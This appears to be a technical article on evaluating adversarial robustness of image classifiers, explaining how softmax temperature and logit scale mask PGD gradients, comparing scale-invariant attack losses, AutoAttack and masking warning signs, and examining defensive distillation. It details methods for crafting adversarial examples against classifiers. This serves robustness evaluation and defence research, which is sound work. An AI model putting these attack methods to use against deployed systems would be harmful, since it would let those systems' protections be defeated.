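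Barron and colleagues calculated how far this growth goes with AdamW, a common training algorithm that also shrinks the weights. The correct class's lead settles near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the algorithm, not the limit on an attacker's changes. The default of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. They add that leads this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training. A small classifier trained long after it has fitted its data could still reach them, and its designer might then mistake the attack's failure for robustness.

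### Examples from published defences

*Reliable evaluation* tested how logit scale affects attacks on neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence with unusually large logits. It ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which is equivalent to using those values as the attack temperature. At T = 1, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Raising the attack temperature alone gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness. On the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. A refined version of PGD using the ordinary cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.67%, and the combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

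A scale effect also appears in a model without such extreme logits. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and multiplied its logits by factors from 10⁻³ to 10³, which is equivalent to lowering T from 1,000 to 0.001. Accuracy under PGD changed markedly, although the scaling did not change the network's prediction for any given image.

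Yu and Xu compared the logits of three defended CIFAR-10 models. For each image, they took the difference between the two largest logits, which is the logit gap when the classifier is right. They then ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 100 with their own loss, MIFPE, which divides an image's logits by its current gap. The last column gives the lowest recorded accuracy for each model, from combined attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

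| Defence | Typical logit gap | Accuracy without attack | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, rescaled logits | Lowest on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 85.14% | 61.43% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | below 10 | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Neural level sets | mostly in the thousands | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.06% | 39.77% |

As expected from underflow, PGD barely changed the accuracy of neural level sets, whose gaps are far above 104. The other two models have gaps too small for underflow, or even for the correct class's term to be lost, yet ordinary PGD overestimated their accuracy by 2 and almost 8 percentage points.

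### Rounding errors or direction?

Yu and Xu attribute these smaller overestimates to rounding. To test this, they repeated the attack with many different gaps, rescaling the logits before every step to keep the gap at the chosen value. On the TRADES model in half precision, accuracy and the share of unmoved pixels were highest once the gap passed the underflow threshold of 16.6. They were lowest at a gap of about 1 and rose again as the gap approached zero. In a calculation for two classes, the size of the error relative to the gradient followed a similar curve.

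The gradient formula suggests another explanation. In a ten-class model, rescaling the logits changes the weights of the wrong classes, and therefore the direction of the attack, even with exact arithmetic. Yu and Xu's comparison of number formats can separate the two explanations, because changing the format changes the rounding but not the direction. They found nearly the same accuracy under ordinary PGD in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit than in 32-bit, so if rounding had caused the overestimate, the overestimate should have disappeared in 64-bit. The rescaled attack is clearly stronger, but a better direction explains this more convincingly than smaller rounding errors do.

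Yu and Xu also looked at images of the TRADES model on which ordinary PGD failed and the rescaled version succeeded. Under ordinary PGD, the logit gap fell quickly towards zero in the first few steps and then stayed just above it. With rescaling, it went smoothly past zero. Yu and Xu attribute the difference to rounding errors that grow near the decision boundary. But dividing the logits by a gap close to zero is equivalent to using a very low attack temperature, which directs the attack towards the runner-up class just when that class is about to win. Ordinary PGD still uses part of each step to raise the logits of the other eight classes.

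Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, extended the analysis to targeted attacks and to the steps after an attack has succeeded. In each setting they identified the factor that multiplies the useful part of the gradient, since a larger factor means a smaller relative error. Written with the temperature T used in the attack, the factors are:

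| Attack | Before it succeeds | After it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | (1 − p of the top class)/T | (p of the top class)/T |
| Targeted | (p of the top class − p of the target)/T | (1 − p of the top class)/T |

The factor 1 − p approaches zero when the top class has nearly all the probability. An untargeted attack on a confident classifier starts in this situation, but a targeted attack reaches it only after the target class has become the top class, when the attacker already has an adversarial example. With the logits (500, 100, 0), the untargeted gradient is zero, while an attack that targets the second class receives the full gradient (∇z₂ − ∇z₁)/T. The software must compute the logarithm of the softmax in one operation, because the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero is infinite. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their experiments don't show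 how much this advantage helps in practice.

For the untargeted attack before it succeeds, the factor is small at both extremes of T and has a single peak between them. With the logits (5, 1, 0), it peaks at 0.10 when T is about 3. It is 0.024 at T = 1 and 0.0066 at T = 100, but only 10⁻⁸ at T = 0.2. An attacker who has to guess T should guess high, because a temperature 30 times too high makes the factor about 16 times smaller, while one 15 times too low makes it about 10 million times smaller.

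Yu and colleagues' error bound assumes that the absolute error can be as large as 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic, however small the gradient is. That assumption suits the term p_y − 1, which comes from subtracting two numbers near 1, but it is too pessimistic for the wrong classes' probabilities, which keep about seven correct digits until they approach underflow. Their results suggest that the exact scale matters little once the logits are in a sensible range. Recalculating the best scale before every step, instead of always rescaling the gap to 1, usually changed measured accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and on two ImageNet models it made the attack slightly weaker.

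### What to record during an attack

An evaluator can check for all of these problems with measurements that add little computation to an attack. The evaluator should take them on the correctly classified images, at the same temperature and in the same number format as the attack.

The evaluator divides each image's logit gap by the attack temperature and plots the distribution to see how many images have lost some or all of their gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's term vanishes when the scaled gap exceeds about 17, and the whole gradient vanishes above about 104. An average can hide the problem because the model may be saturated on only some images. If accuracy under PGD has risen from 5% to 60% and the scaled gap is above 104 on 55% of the images, the whole rise may come from images that the attack never changed beyond its random start. A large gap alone is not evidence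 for or against true robustness.

**Zero entries.** The evaluator can next measure the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero before PGD applies the sign. In Yu and Xu's experiment on the TRADES model, a higher share of unmoved pixels coincided with a larger overestimate. Some zeros are harmless, such as those for black border pixels that don't affect the network's output on a handwritten digit. To find the cause, the evaluator can compute the gradient of the difference between two logits on the same image. If that gradient is normal but the loss gradient is zero, the softmax is the cause and a higher attack temperature should help. If both are zero, another part of the model is blocking the gradient.

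The gradient with respect to the logits has the entries (p_y − 1)/T for the correct class and pⱼ/T for each other class. These should add up to zero, apart from small rounding errors. Barron and colleagues point out that they no longer do once the correct class's term has rounded to zero, because only positive numbers are left. Checking the sum therefore reveals the deceptive range between 17 and 104, which a count of zeros would miss. A simpler sign is a loss of exactly 0 on an image, which cross-entropy can never reach in exact arithmetic.

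**The loss and the gap at every step.** In a working attack the loss rises and the logit gap falls. The shape of the two curves helps to identify the problem:

| What happens during the attack | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The loss stays at 0 and the image doesn't change after the random start | Every term of the gradient has underflowed |
| The image changes but the loss stays at 0 and the gap doesn't shrink | The correct class's term has rounded to zero |
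| The gap shrinks quickly, then stays just above zero | The attack spreads its effort over too many classes, or its steps are too large |
| The loss and the gap are still improving at the last step | The attack needs more steps |

Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated this kind of inspection with six indicators that detect failures in an attack's search, and gave a procedure for fixing each failure. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas and found two kinds of failure that affected many popular attack programs and past evaluations.

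These measurements are better at detecting a missing gradient than a poorly directed one. The hypersphere-embedding model has gaps below 1, so it would show no saturation and no unusual number of zeros, yet ordinary PGD overestimated its accuracy by almost 8 points. The only warning was its small logits, which give all ten classes similar probabilities at T = 1. The attack therefore weights the wrong classes almost equally, as it would on an ordinary model at a high temperature. The attacker has to lower T for such a model instead of raising it. An evaluator who doesn't know which way to change T can run the attack at several temperatures and combine the results.

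## Choosing attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits

If two versions of a model make the same predictions, an attack should do equally well against both. PGD with cross-entropy doesn't, because dividing the logits by a constant changes the gradient of the loss. An evaluator can avoid this problem in several ways, and it makes sense to start with those that need the least new code. Each attack may find adversarial examples that the others miss, so the evaluator should keep every attack's results.

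### Sweeping the attack temperature

The simplest change is to keep PGD and vary T in the attacker's copy of the model:

1. Measure the logit gaps on the correctly classified images and find the median.
2. Choose temperatures on both sides of that median, a factor of ten apart. A median gap of 400 suggests 4, 40, 400 and 4,000.
3. Run PGD at each temperature with the same ε, number of steps and starting points.
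4. Run the original model on all the resulting images.

The median is a good centre because it brings a typical scaled gap to about 1, where PGD worked best on the TRADES model. Step 4 should confirm every success, since the copy and the original predict the same classes. If the two models disagree, the code probably has a bug.

True robust accuracy does not depend on the attack temperature, so if two runs that differ only in temperature give different accuracies, the higher one is an overestimate. If PGD leaves 79% accuracy at one temperature and 40% at another, a reader can reject the 79% figure without knowing why that attack failed. Getting the same accuracy at every temperature is less conclusive, because another part of the model may block the gradient at all of them.

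The rescaling experiment on neural level sets in *Reliable evaluation* was a sweep of this kind. The same paper shows that other adjustments help little when the gradient is missing. It ran PGD on the same model at an ε of 0.031, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. All six versions left exactly 78.94% accuracy, as did a version that adjusts its own step size. A twentyfold change in step size would normally alter the result at least slightly, so the identical figures suggest that the attacks hardly moved from their starting points.

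Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried a far higher temperature on another CIFAR-10 defence, a 110-layer network trained with a replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss. Its designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The table gives the results of PGD with cross-entropy at two step sizes:

| Attack temperature | Step ε/10 | Step ε/2 |
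|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.9% | 2.5% |

The step size made no difference at T = 1 but mattered a lot once the gradient was usable, so an evaluator should tune the step size after choosing the temperature. Croce and Hein tried only one alternative temperature, and a finer sweep might have found an even better one.

In the TRADES sweep by Xu and colleagues, accuracy under their own attack, SI-PGD, stayed level while accuracy under PGD varied.

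A sweep multiplies the computation by the number of temperatures tried. Each run also applies one temperature to every image and every step, although logit gaps differ between images and shrink during the attack.

The evaluator also has to divide the logits by T before the first softmax. Some models return probabilities, and attack software that expects logits then applies a second softmax to them. With logits of (500, 100, 0), such a model returns (1, 0, 0), and its gradient is zero. Dividing those probabilities by T or using any of the losses below doesn't fix this, so the evaluator has to take the logits from the layer before the softmax.

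### The margin loss

A margin loss avoids the softmax altogether. The usual version for PGD is

L = max z_j − z_y

where the maximum is over the wrong classes. This is the logit gap with its sign reversed, so raising the loss closes the gap, and the loss becomes positive when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y for the runner-up class j. It contains no probabilities that could round to zero, so logits of (500, 100, 0) cause no difficulty.

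Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, chose this type of loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST attacks. Two of the candidates subtracted the target class's score from the highest score among the other classes, one using probabilities and the other using logits. With randomly chosen target classes and the same method of keeping pixels in range, the probability version succeeded 44% of the time and the logit version 100%. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but it needed an average ℓ₂ change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit version. These attacks were on an ordinary network, so the softmax can weaken an attack even when the temperature has not been changed.

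The margin loss still depends on scale, because multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the loss and its gradient by 100. PGD discards that factor when it takes the sign. The original attack of Carlini and Wagner doesn't, because it minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · max( max zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

Here δ is the change to the image, t is the target class, and the inner maximum is over all other classes. The constant c sets the weight given to changing the class relative to keeping δ small. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. If the logits become 100 times larger, the best c becomes 100 times smaller, so a fixed c doesn't work equally well at both scales. Carlini and Wagner search for c separately for each attack, which solves the problem if the search covers a wide enough range.

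The constant κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the others, so its effect also depends on the scale of the logits. A κ of 20 is an extreme margin for a network with ordinary logits, but a tiny one for a network whose logits run into the hundreds.

PGD with the margin loss is the best quick check for saturation. On neural level sets, it reduced accuracy to between 40.21% and 42.30%, depending on the step size and momentum, compared with 78.94% for cross-entropy. *Reliable evaluation* warns that a large enough rescaling could in principle mask the margin loss's gradient too, because computers cannot store arbitrarily large or small numbers.

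Its greater weakness is that it considers only one wrong class at a time. The attacker may be unable to reach the runner-up class within the limit, and if the runner-up changes from step to step, the attack keeps changing direction.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

*Reliable evaluation* removed the dependence on scale by dividing one difference between logits by another. The result is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

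DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The maximum is again over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the first class is correct, the loss is −4/5 = −0.8 for the logits (5, 1, 0) and −400/500 = −0.8 for (500, 100, 0). Adding a constant to every logit also doesn't change the loss. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once the classifier is wrong.

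The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. Differentiating the formula at (5, 1, 0) gives

(1/25) (5∇z₂ − 4∇z₃ − ∇z₁)

When the runner-up's logit is far below the correct class's, an attack using the DLR loss can put four times as much weight on lowering the third class as on lowering the correct one. The balance improves as the gap narrows. At logits of (5, 4, 0), the weights are 5 for the runner-up, −1 for the third class and −4 for the correct class. At the decision boundary, the third class has zero weight and the direction matches that of the margin loss. An attack that starts far from the boundary may therefore waste many of its early steps, which could explain why PGD with DLR left between 44.45% and 57.45% accuracy on neural level sets, well above the results for the margin loss.

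Across the 43 ℓ∞ models in the comparison, the DLR loss had less severe failures than the margin loss. With the best version of PGD for each loss, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on any one model and at most 5 points better.

DLR needs at least three classes, so it cannot test a two-class classifier. The margin loss is enough in that case, because there is only one difference between logits. A targeted version of DLR replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t for a target class t. It also uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator, so it needs at least four classes. If the denominator used only the third-largest logit, the loss would always be −1 when the target is the third-ranked class, and would have no gradient.

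### The fast adaptive boundary attack

Croce and Hein removed the loss function instead. Their fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. It treats the network as approximately linear around the current image, which gives an estimated distance to the boundary with each wrong class j:

d_j = |z_j − z_y| / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖

For ℓ∞ attacks, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Suppose the logit gap is 4 and that sum is 200. The estimated distance is then 0.02, which is inside an ε of 8/255 (about 0.031). If the logits become 100 times larger, the gap is 400 and the sum is 20,000, so the estimated distance is still 0.02.

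Each round of the attack then works as follows:

1. Choose the wrong class with the nearest estimated boundary.
2. Find the nearest points on that boundary to the current image and to the original image, keeping all pixels in their valid range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, with a slight overshoot to help cross the real boundary. On CIFAR-10, the point found from the original image gets at most 10% of the weight.
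4. If the new image fools the classifier, record it if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.

A short search along the line between the original and the best result follows at the end.

Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same image if every logit is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same constant. This is because FAB uses the logits only in the distances above and in the equations of the estimated boundaries. Multiplying both sides of such an equation by a positive number doesn't change its solutions. On the network in their temperature experiment, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling or tuning.

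FAB also gives robust accuracy at every ε from a single run, because it records the size of the smallest perturbation it found that makes the classifier get each image wrong. Its full version needs the gradient of every class's logit, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. A targeted version considers one wrong class at a time.

FAB needs useful gradients from the logits, so Croce and Hein's claim that it does not suffer from gradient masking holds for masking by the softmax but not in general. *Reliable evaluation* tested FAB on a defence that makes the network's output jump as the input changes. Targeted FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack, while an attack that used no gradients reduced it to 20.44%.

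### Cosines and automatic rescaling

SI-PGD keeps the cross-entropy loss but replaces the logits. Without its bias term, the logit of class k is ‖W_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k, where W_k is the class's weight vector in the last layer, h is the feature vector from the layer before, and θ_k is the angle between them. Xu and colleagues compute the loss from s · cos θ_k instead, with s = 15. Multiplying the last layer by a positive constant changes the lengths of the weight vectors but not the angles, so it doesn't affect the attack.

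Two cosines differ by at most 2, so the scaled gap never exceeds 30. That rules out complete underflow in 32-bit arithmetic, though the correct class's term could still round to zero.

The drawback of SI-PGD is that it attacks a slightly different classifier. The class with the largest cosine may not have the largest logit if the weight vectors differ in length or the biases are large. On seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, 20 steps of SI-PGD reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points more than PGD with the margin loss did. On a smaller TRADES model, SI-PGD reduced accuracy to 52.24%, but a combination of attacks reduced it to 50.06%.

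MIFPE, the loss of Yu and Xu, automates the temperature sweep by using the current difference between the two largest logits as the attack temperature:

L = CE(z/Δ, y), with Δ = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

If the temperature is set to Δ, the gap between the two largest logits, then (5, 1, 0) gets a temperature of 4 and (500, 100, 0) a temperature of 400, so both become (1.25, 0.25, 0). The software must treat Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With two classes, dividing by Δ always makes the gap exactly 1, so the gradient would be zero if Δ were treated as a variable.

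T-MIFPE, the 2025 successor by Yu and colleagues, replaces Δ with the temperature that minimises their error bound. For (5, 1, 0), this temperature is about 3. They compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD for each. The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 models, and its last column again comes from combined attacks of at least 4,900 steps. YOPO and MMA are variants of adversarial training.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Lowest on record |
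|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Any of the four alternatives exposes the weakness of neural level sets. On YOPO and MMA, however, the margin loss and DLR are weaker than plain cross-entropy, so an evaluator should use them in addition to the ordinary attack, not in place of it. MIFPE is the most dependable single choice in this table, and T-MIFPE adds little. On MMA, all five losses leave accuracy at least 7 points too high. Logit scale cannot explain that gap, because MIFPE and T-MIFPE already correct for scale.

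### Targeted attacks on every class

Attacking each wrong class separately helps against models like MMA. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class appears easiest to reach at the current step, while a targeted attack keeps moving towards one class even if another appears closer at first. With ten classes, the evaluator runs nine attacks per image and counts any wrong prediction as a success, even if it isn't the target class.

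*Reliable evaluation* compared untargeted DLR with five restarts to targeted DLR with nine target classes. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of the 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Accuracy on a model trained with MMA was 50.26% under the untargeted attack and 41.74% under the targeted one, and on another defence it was 48.41% and 35.93%. On MNIST the untargeted attack was usually stronger.

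Targeted attacks take a lot of computation when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the usual compromise is to target only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Changing the test temperature cannot change which classes these are.

### Attacks that avoid the defended model's gradients

The remaining attacks are weaker in general, but a temperature change cannot mask their gradients because they don't use any from the defended model.

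In a transfer attack, the evaluator trains an ordinary network on the same data at T = 1, finds adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the defended model. Carlini and Wagner, who used this test against defensive distillation, recommend raising κ to find examples that fool the ordinary network with high confidence, because these are more likely to fool a second network. An example that transfers proves the defended model is vulnerable if the change stays within the limit, but failure to transfer is only weak evidence of robustness, since the two networks may have learned different functions.

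Transferred adversarial examples have exposed gradient masking in other defences too. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. An adversarially trained version was 80% accurate under the designers' own white-box attack, but only 67% accurate on examples transferred from another model. An attack built for the defence then reduced accuracy to 30%.

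Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but not their gradients. On neural level sets, it left 47.99% robust accuracy, about 31 points less than PGD with cross-entropy. Saturation can still affect it if only the model's probabilities are available. If these are (1, 0, 0) both before and after a change, they don't show whether the change helped.

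Label-only attacks use only the predicted class, so the test temperature cannot affect their results. They typically look for a direction in which the class changes after a short distance, and locate the boundary by testing points along that direction. They need many queries and usually find fewer adversarial examples than a working white-box attack.

Label-only attacks can beat PGD with cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues ran one called RayS on a small network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training. The network kept 53.42% accuracy under RayS and 57.11% under 20-step PGD, even though PGD had full access to the network. PGD with the margin loss lowered accuracy to 52.38%, slightly below RayS, which suggests that the cross-entropy loss had weakened PGD.

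### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, proposed in *Reliable evaluation*, combines four attacks, needs no tuning, and has become the standard minimum test. Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. One of these two attacks uses cross-entropy to minimise confidence in the correct class, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss on nine classes. The remaining two are targeted FAB, also on nine classes, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

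The table shows each component's result on two CIFAR-10 defences with scale problems. The second is the one from Croce and Hein's temperature experiment.

| Attack | Neural level sets | 110-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 93.52% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% | 89.48% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 41.16% | 0.00% |
| FAB, targeted | 40.73% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 35.82% |
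| All four combined | 40.22% | 0.00% |
| Designers' own figure | 43.17% | 31.4% |

"Controlling Neural Level Sets" had reported a robust accuracy within 3 points of the combined result, so anyone who relied on cross-entropy alone would have judged the model far more robust than the paper reported.

Combined accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. It can be much lower than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images. Each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but if they succeed on entirely different images, the combined accuracy is 20%. Athalye and colleagues recommend this image-by-image calculation for any set of attacks.

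AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Its targeted DLR component was the most reliable, staying within 12 points of the best component on every model. The cross-entropy component was up to 89 points worse than the best.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masking. Each should be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the white-box attack works properly. The table separates the two failures that a temperature change can cause. Its last two columns follow from the gradient formula for cross-entropy.

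| Warning sign | If the gradient is zero | If the gradient points in a poor direction |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Unlikely, because neither moves and they tie | Unlikely |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Yes, often by a wide margin | Sometimes |
| Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images | Yes | Rarely |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses | Sometimes | Rarely |
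| Raising ε does not raise the success rate | Yes | Rarely |

Comparison with a black-box attack is the most useful check for temperature effects. It revealed a 31-point error in the measured robustness of the neural level sets model and a smaller error for the MART model, where PGD still had a usable gradient.

The test with no limit works because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can turn any image into one of another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. If the gradient is zero, PGD stays where it started and accuracy does not fall. The evaluator should begin this test from the unaltered image, because a random start of that size would destroy the picture and lower accuracy even if the gradient were zero. Running PGD at a series of limits, such as ε, 2ε, 4ε and 8ε, also checks for the last sign.

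Athalye and colleagues suggest randomly sampling at least 100,000 points per image. Adversarial examples are usually too rare for this to find any, so finding none is little evidence of robustness.

A model can pass all five tests and still be less robust than it appears. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case. The right-hand column shows that most of these tests would miss the poorly directed gradient of the hypersphere-embedding model. A temperature sweep or MIFPE would reveal it.

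### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack's fixed budget is sometimes too small. On the defence with abrupt jumps in its output, the standard run reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Square Attack alone, with twice as many queries and ten restarts, reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Randomised defences are a larger gap. Their output varies between runs on the same image, so attackers average many gradients because a single one can be misleading. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that AutoAttack responds to such a defence only with an easily missed warning that suggests switching to its randomised version. That version contains only gradient attacks, which the paper found can fail when gradients are masked. The paper studied masking in fully differentiable networks where checks found no numerical faults, so an evaluator cannot rule masking out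 by inspecting the design.

It is also unclear which parts of AutoAttack make it effective. *Less is more* identifies three general techniques in it: combining attacks, starting from random points and averaging over random transformations. It notes that their separate effects had not been studied in detail.

AutoAttack counts only wrong predictions, so evaluating a system with a confidence threshold also requires an attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class at the deployed temperature.

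A defence may compute a separate temperature T(x) for each image. Raising T(x) increases the cross-entropy on a correctly classified image without changing its class, so PGD may use its whole perturbation budget to raise the temperature. The attacker should therefore remove the division by T(x), which doesn't change any prediction. The same fix works if the defence draws T at random, and the attacker then doesn't need to average gradients over different temperatures.

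Unlike a single shared temperature, a different temperature Tᵢ for each class can change which class is predicted. An attacker must therefore keep these temperatures, treat zᵢ/Tᵢ as the logits, and rescale them all by the same factor.

Athalye and colleagues add that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is final. If the designers change the temperature in response to an attack, they need to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, such as allowing fewer than several thousand steps, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the classifier more robust.

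### What a credible report contains

A reader can judge a claim that temperature improved robustness only if the report includes:

- the training, test and attack temperatures, and confirmation that the attacks used logits instead of probabilities
- the dataset, the norm, ε, the number of test images and what the attacker knows
- accuracy on unaltered images, the distribution of scaled logit gaps and the share of zero gradient entries
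- robust accuracy at each attack temperature in the sweep
- separate results for cross-entropy, a margin loss, a scale-invariant attack, targeted attacks and at least one attack that uses no gradients from the defended model, followed by the image-by-image combination
- robust accuracy as ε increases, up to the point where it reaches zero
- an adaptive attack on the final version of the defence, with the reasoning behind it
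- the same attacks on a network trained at T = 1 with the same design and data, ideally over several training runs
- the code, the trained weights and the adversarial examples.

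## Worked case: defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, introduced in 2015, is the best-known attempt to make a classifier robust by changing its softmax temperature. In the first tests, it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, other attacks succeeded on every image. The designers had published enough measurements for a careful reader to find most of the warning signs without running an attack.

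### The attack used in the first tests

*Distillation as a Defense* tested its method against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which several of the same researchers had introduced shortly before in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA is designed to make the classifier output a chosen wrong class by changing as few pixels as possible, so its measure of distance is the ℓ₀ norm.

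The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output of the network changes with each pixel. For every pair of pixels, JSMA uses it to compute α, the rate at which the target class's output rises as both pixels get brighter, and β, the same rate for all the other classes added together. The attack considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, picks the pair with the largest value of −αβ, and sets both pixels to full brightness. It repeats this until the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit on the number of changed pixels.

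Working in pairs helps because few single pixels meet both conditions. A pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 fails, and so does one with α = −0.5 and β = −6, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9 and qualify.

On MNIST, JSMA could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29%. People still read roughly 90% of the altered digits correctly when the share of changed pixels was below about that limit, but only 71% when it was higher. JSMA reached its target in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. It took its derivatives from the logits because, according to *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, the softmax produced "extreme derivative values".

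### The procedure

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues changed ordinary distillation in one respect: the second network has the same design as the first, since the aim is robustness and not a smaller model. There are four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same T and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
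3. Train a second network, the student, on the same images with the soft labels, again at T.
4. Deploy the student at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a more robust student. First, they argued that soft labels prevent the student from fitting individual training images too closely, and so improve its behaviour on inputs close to them. For example, if a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the teacher might give 7 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4. An ordinary label would push the student to be certain of the 7, while the soft label lets it learn that the two digits are similar.

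In Papernot et al.'s analysis of defensive distillation, the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so ideal training would reproduce the teacher. Any advantage the student has over the teacher must therefore come from training that falls short of this ideal. Papernot et al. acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to show that the student does better.

### The argument from the Jacobian

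The other reason concerns temperature directly. Differentiating the softmax gives the rate at which the probability of class i changes with pixel j:

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ/T) Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

where the sum covers all classes. Raising T "for fixed values of the logits" shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, as Papernot and colleagues point out, because of the factor 1/T and because the probabilities become more even. A network with a small Jacobian responds weakly to small changes in the image, so an attacker should need larger ones.

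The deployed student runs at T = 1, however, which should undo the effect. The paper argues that lowering T does not change the weights, and that the low sensitivity is "encoded in the weights during training", but it describes this as an intuition that needs further formal analysis.

The intuition fails because training does not hold the logits fixed. As the logits grow to make up for the division by T, they approach z = Tu, where u stands for the logits of an ordinary network. Substituting this into the formula at the training temperature gives

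∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = pᵢ Σₗ pₗ (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂uₗ/∂xⱼ)

T cancels, leaving the Jacobian of an ordinary network at T = 1, so there is no low sensitivity for the weights to retain.

At T = 1, the student's probabilities are softmax(Tu), so its Jacobian has an extra factor of T. For an image with logits of (500, 100, 0), the Jacobian is almost zero because one probability is almost 1. On the boundary between two classes, where each has a probability of one half, the Jacobian is T times as large as in an ordinary network, or a hundred times as large when T = 100. The student's probabilities are therefore flat around most images and change abruptly at the boundary. The boundary has not moved, and a small Jacobian at an image gives no information about how far away it is.

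### The reported results

Papernot and colleagues trained nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took 100 test images from each dataset and ran JSMA on every image with each of the nine wrong classes as the target. That made 900 attempts per network, each limited to 112 changed values. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Training temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
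| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images only slightly. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

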